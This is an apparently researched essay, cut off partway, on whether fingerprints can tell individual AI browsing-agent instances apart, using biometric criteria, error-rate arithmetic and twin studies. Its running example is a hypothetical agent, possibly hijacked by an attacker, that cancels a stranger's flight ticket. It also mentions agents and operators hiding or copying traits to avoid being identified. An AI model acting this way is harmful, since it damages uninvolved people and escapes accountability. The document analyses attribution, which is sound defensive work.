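# Can biometric criteria identify individual AI agents on the web? Distinctiveness and permanence of agent fingerprints

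## Agent instances, fingerprints and the biometric criteria

AI browsing agents are programs that use a large language model to operate a web browser on someone's behalf, reading pages, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use, a program anyone can download and run. A website can record how an agent's browser is configured, how it connects and how it types and moves. Engineers call this record a fingerprint, by analogy with a human biometric that belongs to one individual and stays the same for years. The analogy may not hold for agents, because people can start a thousand copies of a program in a minute.

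Suppose staff at a flight-booking site find in their logs that a visitor cancelled a stranger's ticket. The visitor filled in the cancellation form in under two seconds, so the staff suspect an agent. They have the visitor's IP address, the headers of each request, the browser attributes and the timing of every keystroke. They want to know which agent did it, but "which agent" can mean at least six things.

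### The layers of a visiting agent

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a measurement study of seven agents, describes how developers typically build a browsing agent. A language model does the reasoning and planning. Software called the harness shows the model the current page as a screenshot, as the page's underlying structure, or as both. The model outputs an instruction, such as a click on a certain button, and the harness carries it out in the browser, often through an automation library such as Playwright. This cycle then repeats. The browser runs on a host machine, which may be the user's own laptop or a server that the vendor rents. A session is one continuous run, with its own history and task, on behalf of a user who asked for the job or an operator who runs agents in bulk.

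In the case of the cancelled ticket, the answer to "which agent?" depends on the level. The model might be a certain version of Claude, which an enormous number of other sessions are using at that moment. The harness might be Browser Use 0.9.2. The browser is some build of Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and the host might be a cloud machine that serves a different customer an hour later. The session is the run that began at 3:09 with an instruction to cancel the ticket. The user is the person who gave that instruction or, if an attacker hijacked the agent, the person whose agent it was.

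If the site knows the product, meaning the named agent system, it can complain to the vendor or block the product, but blocking also affects every innocent customer of that vendor. To undo one cancellation and hold someone responsible, the site needs to identify the session and, through it, the user.

### When two sessions are the same instance

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own session, memory and task, working for one user or operator. Under this definition, it is unclear whether a session that someone saves and reopens the next day is still the same instance.

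Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked through such cases in *IDs for AI Systems* because they wanted to give each instance an identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. They distinguish the system, which is a model plus the software that runs it, from the instance, which corresponds to a context window (the text the model can take into account at one time) and an initial user. For most purposes, an instance is a chat session. They note that this short definition leaves out memory, and a fuller version in their appendix uses an interaction history instead. The table compares their treatment of the awkward cases with three tests that a site or vendor might apply. In the fourth column, a process is a single running program on a computer.

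| Case | Shared memory? | Same account? | Same process? | Treatment by Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user reloads yesterday's saved session | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Keeps its identifier, tentatively |
| A user regenerates a reply and continues both versions | Up to the fork | Yes | Perhaps | Two instances, linked to their common ancestor |
| An agent starts ten sub-agents | Whatever it passes on | Usually | Usually not | Separate instances, linked to the parent |
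| Two users merge their sessions into one | Some or all of both | No | Usually not | A third, new instance |
| Two customers open the same product | No | No | Usually not | Two instances |

No single test gives the intuitive answer on every row. The account test counts ten sub-agents as one instance, even though only one of them may have done the damage. The process test counts a reloaded session as a new instance. Where agents sign their requests with a cryptographic key, the key would settle the matter by definition, but an operator can give one key to any number of sessions. Memory seems the most natural test, but Chan and colleagues point out that a user can easily get around it by copying the old conversation into a new session by hand, which leaves the vendor with no record of a reload.

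The least settled case seems to be an agent that keeps notes about its user but starts each morning with a fresh context window. It is a new instance each day if instances are defined by context window, but arguably the same one for as long as the notes survive if they are defined by interaction history. Chan and colleagues observe that the choice of definition matters little for an identifier's usefulness when ancestors and descendants are linked, since an investigator can follow the links, but a fingerprint doesn't provide such links.

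For fingerprints, the definition of an instance determines how hard the problem is. If an instance is one session, it may last only minutes; the agents that Wang and colleagues studied typically finished a task within three. A trait can easily stay constant for that long, but the same instance never returns to the site, so the fingerprint is nearly useless for recognising a returning offender. Recognition would be useful if an instance lasted for months, but the trait would then have to survive browser updates, new tasks and perhaps a change of model.

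### Browser, network and behavioural fingerprints

A browser fingerprint combines the attributes that a browser reveals to scripts on a page, such as fonts, screen size, graphics output and time zone. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent consistently reported 13 processor cores and a font list with a single entry, Calibri. This odd combination makes the product easy to spot, but it describes machines that OpenAI set up, so other customers' sessions on those machines presumably show it too. On the researchers' own Mac, three different products (OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Browser Use) produced the same browser fingerprint because the script measured the Mac.

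A network fingerprint consists of traits of the connection. One is the order in which a client lists the ciphers it supports in the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection. Another is the set of HTTP headers, the information sent with every request, including the browser's name and preferred languages. Andriamilanto, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication*, gathered 16 header fields alongside 200 attributes read by script. Headers need no script, so a site gets them from every visitor. Much of their content comes with the browser build and is therefore the same for everyone who runs that build.

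A behavioural fingerprint is the pattern and timing of typing, scrolling, pointing and navigation. Such behaviour is an established kind of biometric for people. Alrawili, AlQahtani and Khan (2023), in *Comprehensive Survey*, class typing rhythm and mouse movement as things "a user does", alongside things a user knows or owns. An agent's typing rhythm can instead be set in its code. Skyvern, an open-source agent, enters a long text into a field all at once except for the last 20 characters, which it types with a pause of 10 milliseconds between keys. Wang and colleagues measured an average pause of 9.52 milliseconds, then found the 10-millisecond setting in the source code. Every copy of that version has the same setting, whereas a person's typing rhythm comes from their own hands and habits.

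### The seven criteria

The idea of grading identifiers against a list of requirements is older than browser fingerprinting. Clarke (1994) surveyed how organisations identify people and assessed names, codes, tokens and bodily traits against requirements that included universality, uniqueness, permanence and collectibility. The survey concluded that no basis for identification "fulfils all desirable characteristics". *Biometric Identification* (Jain, Hong and Pankanti, 2000) set out the seven criteria that became standard. Four apply to the trait itself and three (performance, acceptability and circumvention) apply to a working system. The paper also included three experts' ratings of eight traits, from faces to voices. None scored high on every criterion. Voice and signature, which depend at least partly on behaviour, both scored low on uniqueness and permanence.

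In 2000, the criteria required that no two people share the trait and that it never change. *An Introduction to Biometric Recognition* (Jain, Ross and Prabhakar, 2004) required only that any two people be "sufficiently different" in the trait and that the trait be sufficiently invariant with respect to the matching criterion. Both requirements became matters of degree, to be judged together with the method of comparison. Here are the seven criteria in roughly their 2004 form, each with an interpretation for software agents.

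| Criterion | For people | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Every person has the trait | Every instance shows the trait, whatever product it belongs to |
| Distinctiveness | Any two people differ enough in it | Any two instances differ enough, including two copies of one product |
| Permanence | The trait varies little enough over time | One instance keeps the trait across visits, tasks and updates |
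| Collectability | Someone can measure it quantitatively | A site can record it during an ordinary visit |
| Performance | Accuracy, speed and cost in working conditions | Error rates, delay and computing cost on the site's real traffic |
| Acceptability | People tolerate its use in daily life | Users and operators tolerate the collection and the tracking it allows |
| Circumvention | How easily fraud fools the system | How easily an operator can alter, hide or copy the trait |

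Andriamilanto and colleagues had already adapted the list of criteria from people to browsers. They considered universality and collectability satisfied because the headers every browser sends are a fingerprint by themselves. This is reasonable, but a header can meet both criteria and still barely distinguish one browser from another. They collected their data on two French web pages, and 98.15% of the language headers contained the code for French.

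Behavioural traits may not be universal among agents. By default, four of the seven products studied by Wang and colleagues paste text or fill the field by program instead of typing key by key, so they have no typing rhythm to measure. Human biometrics has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Jain, in *Biometric Recognition*, cites an official US estimate that about two percent of people cannot give a good-quality fingerprint because of injuries, manual work or dry skin.

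Circumvention also works differently for agents. *Some Research Problems in Biometrics* (Ross, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) lists three aims an attacker may have: to invent an identity that several people can share, to disguise a trait to avoid recognition, or to copy someone else's trait to pass for them. Against a fingerprint scanner, each of these takes some skill, such as making an artificial finger, but an agent's operator can attempt all three by editing settings.

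The two most important criteria are distinctiveness and permanence, which Ross and colleagues (who say "persistence") call the central tenets of biometrics. They add that knowledge of both is incomplete even for human fingerprints, faces, irises and voices, and that people often infer them from error rates instead of studying the trait itself. It would be unfair to hold agents to a standard of proof that human biometrics has never met, but it is reasonable to ask for error rates.

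### Enrolment, matching and two kinds of error

A biometric system first enrols an individual by measuring it one or more times and storing a compact summary, called a template. It can then perform verification or identification. Verification is a one-to-one test of whether a visitor is the enrolled individual it is taken to be. Identification is a one-to-many search for which enrolled individual, if any, the visitor is.

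The cancelled ticket calls for identification, unless the staff already suspect a particular instance. It is also a case of what Jain and colleagues call negative recognition, in which the system has to establish that somebody is the person they deny being. In the 2004 paper, they argue that passwords and keys cannot do this, because those work only for someone who wants to be recognised. This is the best reason to care about agent fingerprints, since a dishonest agent can decline to identify itself by the other means an honest one could use.

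Two measurements of the same individual almost never agree exactly, so the system computes a similarity score and accepts a match when the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different individuals that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same individual that it wrongly rejects. According to Jain, lookalikes such as identical twins increase false matches, while variation within one person, from ageing or from a finger placed at a different angle, increases false non-matches. In terms of the biometric criteria, false matches are failures of distinctiveness and false non-matches are failures of permanence.

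A small invented example shows how changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A site compares ten pairs of visits and scores each pair from 0 to 100. In five pairs, both visits came from the same agent instance, and the scores are 95, 88, 80, 71 and 58. In the other five, the visits came from different instances, and the scores are 76, 62, 49, 37 and 20.

| Accept at or above | Different instances accepted | False match rate | Same instance rejected | False non-match rate |
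|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76, 62 | 2 of 5 = 40% | none | 0% |
| 70 | 76 | 1 of 5 = 20% | 58 | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| 80 | none | 0% | 71, 58 | 2 of 5 = 40% |

At a threshold of 70, both rates are 20%. This shared value is the equal error rate, which is useful for comparing systems, but sites don't have to operate at that threshold and many shouldn't. Jain and colleagues note that police searching for a suspect can tolerate many false matches because an examiner can rule them out by hand, while false matches must be rare when controlling entry to a secure building. Attributing harm seems to me to involve both situations, since a lenient threshold is fine for listing suspects but a ban or an accusation needs a strict one.

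Chan and colleagues similarly warn that relying too heavily on agent identifiers could lead to false accusations against users, and they advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

False matches and false rejections trade off, so the rate of one means little without the rate of the other. Ross and colleagues report that, at a false match rate of 0.01%, a leading fingerprint system wrongly rejected 0.036% of genuine comparisons, and a leading voice system, tested on speakers of several languages, wrongly rejected 39%.

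Identification is harder than verification because each additional comparison adds a chance of a false match. Suppose a site compares a visitor it has never enrolled with *N* templates, and each comparison has a false match probability *p*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 1,000 templates, that chance is about 63% when *p* is 0.1% and about 9.5% when *p* is 0.01%. Comparisons between agents may not be independent, however. A visitor that resembles one copy of a product closely enough to match it probably resembles the other copies too, so false matches would tend to occur together.

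The example also depends on the visitor being unknown to the system. In a closed-set test, every visitor belongs to a class or individual that the system already knows, so the system only has to pick the best match. In an open-set test, some visitors are unknown, so the system must also be able to report that there is no match. The web is an open set because anyone can release a new agent, and most instances that visit a site will never have visited it before.

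### Why a high F1 score is not a verification error rate

Studies of agent fingerprints usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the agent product Manus, for example, precision is the share of visits labelled Manus that came from Manus, and recall is the share of visits from Manus that were labelled Manus. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes.

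Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to sort visits into eight classes, the seven agent products and "human", and reached an F1 of 0.9994 from behaviour alone. They were testing whether a site can tell these products from people and from one another, and for that purpose the result is excellent. But every Manus run carried the label "Manus", and all 56 human participants shared the label "human", so a classifier can score perfectly without being able to tell one participant from another, or one Manus run from the next.

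A classifier can distinguish agent products perfectly and still fail to identify individual instances. Suppose 500 instances of Manus and 500 of Skyvern visit a site, and its classifier never confuses the two products, so its F1 is 1. The site then uses this classifier to check whether a visitor is a particular suspect instance, and accepts any instance of the same product. It never rejects the suspect itself, so the false non-match rate is zero. But it also accepts 499 of the 999 other instances, so the false match rate is about 50%. If the site compares the suspect only with other instances of the same product, the false match rate is 100%.

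The second figure matters for the cancelled ticket because, once the staff know that Manus filled in the form, the remaining candidates are all Manus instances. To measure how well a fingerprint separates them, an experimenter would have to run many instances of one product on comparable hosts, label each instance separately, observe each more than once, and count the errors between pairs of instances.

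## What theory allows when agents are copies of one another

An experiment on many instances of one product can find only the differences in their traces. How much difference a site needs depends on how many agents it has to tell apart. Researchers who study browser fingerprints measure this with anonymity sets, unicity and entropy.

### Anonymity sets, unicity and entropy

An anonymity set consists of all members of a population that show the same fingerprint. If 400 instances show fingerprint *f*, a site that records *f* knows that its visitor is one of those 400 and nothing more. The unicity rate measures how often such a set has only one member. Andriamilanto and colleagues compute it as

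unicity rate = (fingerprints that exactly one browser showed) / (distinct pairs of a fingerprint and a browser that showed it)

Suppose five browsers show the fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c*, *c* and *c*. Two of the five have a fingerprint that no other browser shares, so the unicity rate is 40%. The rate generally falls as the population grows and rises as more attributes are collected. Some populations have a low rate anyway, and Andriamilanto and colleagues give the example of a university's standardised browsers. A thousand copies of one agent on rented servers are probably more like those browsers than like the general public's.

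Entropy measures distinctiveness in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. A value that a share *q* of the population shows is worth −log₂ *q* bits, and the entropy of an attribute is the average over all its values:

*H* = −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*

In the French data, 98.48% of browsers reported the same time zone. Seeing that time zone gives a site about 0.02 bits of identifying information. Any other time zone gives at least 6 bits, but so few browsers report one that the average stays low.

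Singling out one member of a population of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits of information, or about 23.3 bits for 10 million agents. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with a single product, Meta's AI agent Muse, in a month and a half. One account can start many sessions, so the number of instances is presumably higher.

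The 23.3 bits are a minimum, and they suffice only if somebody assigns each agent a different value. If each agent draws its value at random from 10 million possibilities, it has only about a 37% chance of having a unique one. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 30 bits. Making it likely that no two agents share a value takes far more, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Candel (2023), in *The Theoretical Limits of Biometry*, shows that this requires roughly *N*² possible patterns, or 2 log₂ *N* bits. For 10 million agents that is 46.5 bits, and even then the chance of at least one collision is about 40%. Noise raises the requirement further, because the system must tolerate differences between measurements of the same individual.

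A single entropy figure for agents deserves little trust, because the figures for humans vary so widely. Candel collects published estimates that range from 10 to 249 bits for the iris and from 12.6 to 46.9 bits for the face. At 12.6 bits, a face could single out one person among about 6,000, and at 46.9 bits it could easily single out one among everyone alive. Candel could not tell whether the methods or the quality of the data caused the spread.

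The number of bits also depends on the population. If one visit in 1,000 to a site comes from Muse, recognising Muse provides about 10 bits relative to all the site's traffic. It provides none for telling Muse instances apart, since they all share the trait. Biometrics researchers, including Ross and colleagues, call similar traits in people, such as age, height or hair colour, soft biometrics. Ross and colleagues note that these traits can narrow a search without identifying the individual.

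Individuals can be identified even in a large population if its members differ. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known points from a person's movements would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, and found that the risk falls only slowly as the dataset grows. But people live and work in different places, whereas copies of an agent may not differ at all.

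### Why no classifier can separate identical copies

We can derive the central limit on fingerprinting copies by considering two instances, A and B, and the whole trace *x* that a site records during a visit, including browser attributes, headers and the timing of every action.

1. Suppose A and B produce traces from the same distribution, so that every possible trace *x* is exactly as probable from A as from B.
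2. A classifier, however elaborate, is a rule that takes *x* and answers "A" or "B". Let *a* be the probability that it answers "A" when A is the visitor.
3. B's traces have the same distribution, so the classifier also answers "A" with probability *a* when B is the visitor.
4. It is therefore right on a share *a* of A's visits and a share 1 − *a* of B's visits. If A and B visit equally often, its accuracy is ½*a* + ½(1 − *a*) = ½.

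If agents A and B are copies, a system that accepts A with probability *a* also accepts B with probability *a*. When it tries to accept A and reject B, its false non-match rate is 1 − *a* and its false match rate is *a*. The two add up to 100% at every threshold, so the equal error rate is 50%, no better than a coin toss. More training data or a larger neural network makes no difference, because the proof holds for any classifier.

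If the distributions differ slightly, the best possible accuracy is ½ + *d*/2, where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that A and B give to the same set of traces. With *d* = 0.1, the best classifier is right 55% of the time.

An investigator can put the same result as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses:

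LR = P(*x* | A was the visitor) / P(*x* | B was the visitor)

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. For identical copies the ratio is 1, so the evidence does not change the odds. Suppose 1,000 Manus sessions were running when somebody cancelled the stranger's ticket, and the staff had no other reason to suspect any one of them more than the rest. The trace might be overwhelming evidence for Manus over a human visitor or a rival product, but the probability that any particular session cancelled the ticket would still be 1 in 1,000. Similarly, DNA evidence can exclude nearly everybody else, but *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* notes that DNA alone cannot separate identical twins.

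Two copies with the same task will rarely produce identical clicks, because language models usually choose their outputs with some randomness. These differences don't distinguish the copies, because both draw from the same distribution of behaviour, and a quirk in one session doesn't predict which copy will show it next. Watching for longer doesn't help either. Both copies are equally likely to produce any given visit, so each visit has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a hundred independent visits have a combined ratio of 1¹⁰⁰, which is still 1.

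Candel describes a measure from earlier work, biometric information, that captures this in one number. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of comparisons within one individual and the distribution of comparisons between individuals. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, as they are for identical copies, because two visits by one copy differ as much as two visits by different copies.

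The proof depends on the assumption in step 1, which must hold after each instance has set whatever it will keep. Suppose two fresh installations each draw a random number on first launch, store it and show it on every visit. They have the same distribution before the draw, but afterwards one always shows 7041 and the other 2298, so a site can separate them perfectly.

Something close to this happened in the French data. Andriamilanto and colleagues normally merged records that had the same fingerprint and the same scrambled IP address, treating them as one browser that had lost its cookie. They made an exception when the cookie identifiers alternated (one, then another, then the first again), which they took as a good sign that several identical browsers shared one connection. The researchers could tell these copies apart only by the cookie identifier, a random number they had stored in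 each browser.

### What can make two copies differ

Instances of the same product usually differ in some way because they run on different machines for different people. Some of these differences belong to the instance and others to its surroundings. One way to tell them apart is to move an instance to a new host and start a second copy on the old one. A trait belongs to the instance if it moves with the instance and the second copy lacks it, but to the surroundings if the second copy picks it up.

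| Difference | What a site might see | What it marks | After a move to a new host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Graphics output or timing that varies between machines | The host | Stays behind |
| Network path | IP address, connection delay | The connection | Usually changes |
| User | Language, names and addresses in forms | The user | Remains, and also appears in the user's other agents |
| Task history | Pages visited, order of steps | The job | Remains until the next job |
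| Stored identifier | A cookie | The browser profile | Moves if the operator moves the profile |
| Memory | Choices that depend on earlier sessions | The instance and any copy of its memory | Moves with the instance |

Machines with the same specifications can still differ because of small physical variations in their components. On a user's own laptop, such a difference might persist for years and point to the right household, but on a rented server it would point to whichever customer's agent was running there at the time.

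Memory comes closest to distinguishing one instance from another. An agent that remembers a bad experience with one airline might skip that airline's flights on every later visit. A site would see this only through the agent's choices, and might need many visits to distinguish a remembered preference from an instruction the user gave that morning. Memory is also easy to duplicate. Once a user copies an old conversation into a new session, both sessions draw on the same memories.

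Details such as the address and time of a visit can still settle a particular case. If only one session was using a certain address at 3:09, the vendor can look up whose it was. The staff then make the identification from the vendor's log and use the fingerprint only to learn whom to ask. If the vendor kept no log, or the operator of an open-source agent refuses to answer, the staff can identify only the connection.

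### Identical twins and chance in development

Identical twins are the nearest human equivalent of two copied agents, since they start from one genome. How well a biometric system tells them apart depends heavily on the trait it measures.

Face recognition does worst at telling identical twins apart. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, tested algorithms on 698 pairs of identical and fraternal twins. They set the threshold so that two different people of the same sex, drawn from a general set of police photographs, would falsely match once in 10,000 comparisons. At that threshold, five of the most accurate algorithms falsely matched identical twins in at least 99.5% of comparisons. The rare correct rejections involved twins who looked different from each other or photographs with hats.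 A handful of algorithms had low false match rates on twins, but they also failed to match two pictures of the same person. Algorithms that performed better on the general population did no better on twins, and a better classifier would similarly not help with identical agents.

Fingerprints distinguish identical twins well. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Fingerprint Recognition with Identical Twin Fingerprints*, took six impressions of four fingers from each member of 83 identical pairs. With a commercial matcher, the equal error rate was 5.38% for unrelated people and 5.83% for twins. A second matcher gave a wider gap. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because they made only 332 comparisons between twins and took all the prints on one day.

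The irises of twins are almost as different as those of strangers. Daugman and Downing (2020) compared digital codes of iris patterns from 100 pairs of twins in *Broken Symmetries, Random Morphogenesis, and Biometric Distance*. When they compared one twin's left eye with the other's left eye, or right with right, the codes differed in 44.8% of their bits on average, against 45.1% for unrelated eyes. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to make the system mistake one twin for the other. One weakness is that the database's compilers judged the twins identical from their faces, without DNA tests.

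| Trait | Measure | People in general | Identical twins | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | False match rate at a fixed threshold | 0.01% | 99.5–99.6% | Hanaoka and colleagues |
| Fingerprint | False match rate at a 3.5% false non-match rate | 0.3% | 1% | Daugman and Downing, from a 2002 study |
| Fingerprint, commercial matcher | Equal error rate | 5.38% | 5.83% | Tao and colleagues |
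| Fingerprint, second matcher | Equal error rate | 5.94% | 8.67% | Tao and colleagues |
| Voice | Equal error rate | 0.5% | 1.0% | Tao and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| Iris | Average share of code bits that disagree | 45.1% | 44.8% | Daugman and Downing |

How well a biometric trait distinguishes identical twins depends on how much of it genes determine. Genes strongly shape the face. In a fingerprint, they influence the broad pattern, such as a loop or a whorl. Tao and colleagues found that corresponding fingers of twins had the same pattern type 74% of the time, against 32% for randomly chosen fingers. The fine details of the ridges depend much more on chance in the womb. In the iris, colour and general texture are heritable, and untrained people can recognise twins' eyes from them, but the detailed pattern that the algorithms use is close to random. *Epigenetic Biometric Features*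 also considers the eyes of future human clones. These would be genetically identical, as one person's left and right eyes already are, and the codes of those two eyes differ as much as strangers' do.

An agent's product is comparable to a fingerprint's pattern type, and telling instances apart needs something comparable to the ridge details. This requires a random event that happens once per instance and has a lasting effect that shows up in the trace. Small manufacturing differences between chips meet these conditions, but they belong to the host. A random identifier stored on first launch also meets them, as long as the agent keeps presenting it. A harness could also choose a random typing speed once per installation and keep it, but Skyvern uses the same 10-millisecond pause in every copy.

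Even a stored random value is a weaker identifier than an iris. A body grown from a copied genome develops its own iris pattern, because chance affects development. But copying a virtual machine after first launch also copies the stored value, so a thousand clones can start with the same identifier. The operator can also delete the value.

Experience may also make copies differ. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* describes how chemical marks on twins' DNA diverge with age as the twins live in different environments, and the memories of copied agents might diverge in a similar way. This divergence may be too small to tell the agents apart. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the algorithms gave older twins lower similarity scores, but most identical pairs still scored above the threshold.

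The comparison with twins also applies to permanence. Daugman and Downing observe that identical twins look more like each other at any given age than either looks like their own younger or older self. Two copies of an agent probably behave the same way when the vendor updates both, so each may then match the other's new fingerprint better than its own old one.

### Why randomisation makes sessions unique but not recognisable

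A random value helps identify an instance only if the instance keeps it. Suppose 1,000 instances of a product each visit a site twice, and the software includes a random 64-bit value in its fingerprint. Whether the fingerprint differs between instances and stays the same across an instance's two visits depends on when the software draws that value.

| When the software draws the value | Distinct fingerprints in 2,000 visits | Do an instance's two visits agree? | Bits about which instance it is |
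|---|---|---|---|
| Once per release | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Once per instance | 1,000 | Yes | About 10 |
| Anew for every visit | 2,000 | No | 0 |

Drawing the value anew for every visit gives a unicity rate of 100% and the highest entropy of all, yet it tells the site nothing about who has come back. The useful quantity is the mutual information between trace and instance:

*I* = *H*(trace) − *H*(trace | instance)

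The first term is the variation across all visits, and the second is the variation that remains once the instance is known. Fresh randomness adds 64 bits to both, so the added bits cancel. With this randomness, the false match rate is practically zero, but the false non-match rate is practically 100%.

If a researcher records each instance only once, the unicity rate is 100% whether a value is permanent and unique to each instance or changes on every visit. A high unicity rate from single visits is therefore no evidence that a site could recognise an agent again. Testing for that requires at least two visits from each instance, preferably with a restart in between.

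### How false matches grow with the number enrolled

Even a distinctive and permanent trait has some error rate, and errors accumulate in a search. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match for an unenrolled visitor is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as before.

For *p*, take 0.61%, the equal error rate that Andriamilanto and colleagues obtained with a simple matcher on browsers that people use.

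| Enrolled templates | Chance of at least one false match | Expected number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 46% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 6.1 |

A matcher that is right more than 99% of the time in one-to-one tests will return a false match in almost every search of 1,000 templates. When the probability of a false match in a single comparison, *p*, is very small, the chance of at least one false match among *N* templates is about *N* × *p*. Daugman concludes in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification* that an identifier must be roughly *N* times better than a verifier to achieve comparable odds. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% with 10 million templates, *p* would have to be about one in a billion.

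Searching for duplicates among all enrolled agents is harder still, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. Daugman calculates in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* that a system with a false match rate of 0.1% will more likely than not confuse at least one pair among 38 people, and that a system with a rate of 0.61% will do so among 16.

Unknown visitors also make false matches more likely. Candel shows that the chance of at least one false match is roughly proportional to the number of templates times the number of visits from unenrolled individuals, as long as that chance is small. The effect is greatest in systems that try to recognise everyone who passes, as a website would. With 1,000 templates, a million visits from unknown agents and a *p* of one in a billion, a site should still expect about one false match.

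A stricter threshold can compensate for all this if the scores of different individuals rarely come near the threshold. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* argues this for the iris, where tiny adjustments to the threshold are enough for databases of national size. Daugman predicts a false match rate of 1 in 3.1 million when up to 33% disagreement between two iris codes is accepted, and 1 in 1.1 billion when the limit is 30%. NIST measured 1 in 2 billion at the 30% setting. This works for the iris because its codes contain about 245 bits of entropy, which makes chance agreement extremely rare.

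This remedy doesn't work for copies. If comparing two copies gives the same distribution of scores as comparing one copy with itself, any threshold that rejects the other copies also rejects the one being sought. Hanaoka and colleagues found nearly the same problem with twins' faces, where a threshold high enough to separate the twins would have made the system useless for everyone else.

Copies also break the independence assumption, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose there are 164 equally common products, and a fingerprint identifies the product perfectly but cannot distinguish between its instances. Two random visitors then match with probability 1/164, or 0.61%. If a site enrols 1,000 instances, 100 from each of ten products, the formula predicts a false match in 99.8% of searches for unknown visitors. The true figure is 10/164, or 6.1%, because a visitor matches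 only if it comes from one of those ten products, in which case it matches all 100 enrolled copies. If the staff already know that the visitor comes from an enrolled product, a false match is certain.

For human faces, an average error rate can hide this problem because few people have an identical twin (about 1 in 120, according to Daugman and Downing). Nearly every instance of a popular agent has thousands of copies, so an average over a mixture of products reveals little about how well those copies can be told apart. Forecasts from small tests have the same problem. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) proposes a two-parameter model that predicts how the share of people correctly identified changes between a small experiment and a real population. Applying such a model to agents would require a sample with many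 copies of each product, because a sample with one instance of each would make the task look much easier than it is.

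## Large studies of browsers used by people

Researchers have fingerprinted millions of browsers that people use, and their results are the main reason to think that fingerprints could identify anything. In one of these studies, Andriamilanto and colleagues applied the biometric criteria to browsers and found the 0.61% equal error rate cited in the last section.

### Two million French browsers

Andriamilanto and colleagues studied browser fingerprints collected from December 2016 to June 2017 by a script on a political news page and a weather forecast page of one of the 15 most visited French websites. The script recorded 216 attributes from visitors who had consented to cookies. It also stored a random identifier in a cookie that lasted six months, and visits with the same identifier counted as the same browser. After cleaning, the data contained 4,145,408 fingerprints from 1,989,365 browsers.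 The researchers also split some composite attributes into parts, for a total of 262 attributes.

The unicity rate, the share of fingerprints found in only one browser, was 81.8%. This figure covers each browser's whole history, so a browser with an unusual font and fifty successive fingerprints adds fifty unique fingerprints. When the researchers kept only the latest fingerprint of each browser, the rate was still 81.3%, and 94.7% of fingerprints each belonged to eight browsers or fewer.

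Phones were much harder to tell apart. Their unicity rate was 39.9% in the full data and about 42% with only the latest fingerprints, against roughly 84% for desktop computers. Phone browsers are less customisable, and most phones in the data had no plugins to list.

The most distinctive attribute, at about 9.2 bits, was a canvas, an image that the script asks the browser to draw. The researchers' canvas combined text, emojis, curves and overlapping ellipses, and its pixels vary with the software and hardware that draw them. The height of the browser window provided about 8.5 bits, although it depends partly on how the user has arranged the screen. Adding these figures would overstate the total because the information they measure overlaps.

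Collecting a fingerprint took a median of 2.92 seconds, and 95% of fingerprints took less than 10.42 seconds. Measuring the nine slowest attributes meant waiting about two seconds to see whether a browser extension would alter the page, so a site that needed fingerprints faster could omit them. Half of the fingerprints took up less than 7,550 bytes. Neither time nor storage is a serious obstacle for a website, though a short visit may end before such a thorough script finishes.

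### How much the fingerprints changed

On average, more than 91% of a browser's 262 attributes stayed the same from one fingerprint to the next, even when the two were taken nearly six months apart. That allows for about 24 changes. Most attributes changed very rarely, but a few changed often. One header, which tells servers how to handle stored copies of a page, stayed the same in only 71% of comparisons.

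The 91% figure is too low in one respect. The researchers discarded repeat visits on which nothing had changed, so every pair they compared differed in some way. They therefore describe the result as a lower bound.

However, they compared each fingerprint only with the next different one from the same browser. If a browser changed slightly every week, they compared each week's fingerprint with the following week's, but never December's with June's. They compared two fingerprints 170 days apart only if the browser's owner stayed away or its configuration hardly changed in between. A browser that visits regularly could therefore change by well over 9% in total over six months.

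Changes in a browser's fingerprint over time are acceptable for logging in, because the site can update the stored fingerprint after every successful login. Investigators who want to match today's visitor to a six-month-old incident may not have fingerprints from the visits in between.

Using cookies as labels may also have made browsers look more stable than they were. If a user deleted the cookie and the fingerprint had also changed, the researchers could not link the two records, so they counted a new browser and missed the change. FAU's *Study on Browser Fingerprinting*, which has run since 2016, instead emails each participant a personal link every week, so the researchers know whose fingerprint they are measuring without a cookie.

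### How the 0.61% error rate came about

Andriamilanto and colleagues tested a deliberately simple way of verifying a browser at login:

1. They divided the data into six monthly samples, on the assumption that users log in at least once a month or accept a more demanding check.
2. Within each month, they paired each fingerprint of a browser with that browser's next one. These were the genuine pairs.
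3. They then paired randomly chosen fingerprints from two different browsers in the same month, and kept as many of these impostor pairs as there were genuine pairs.
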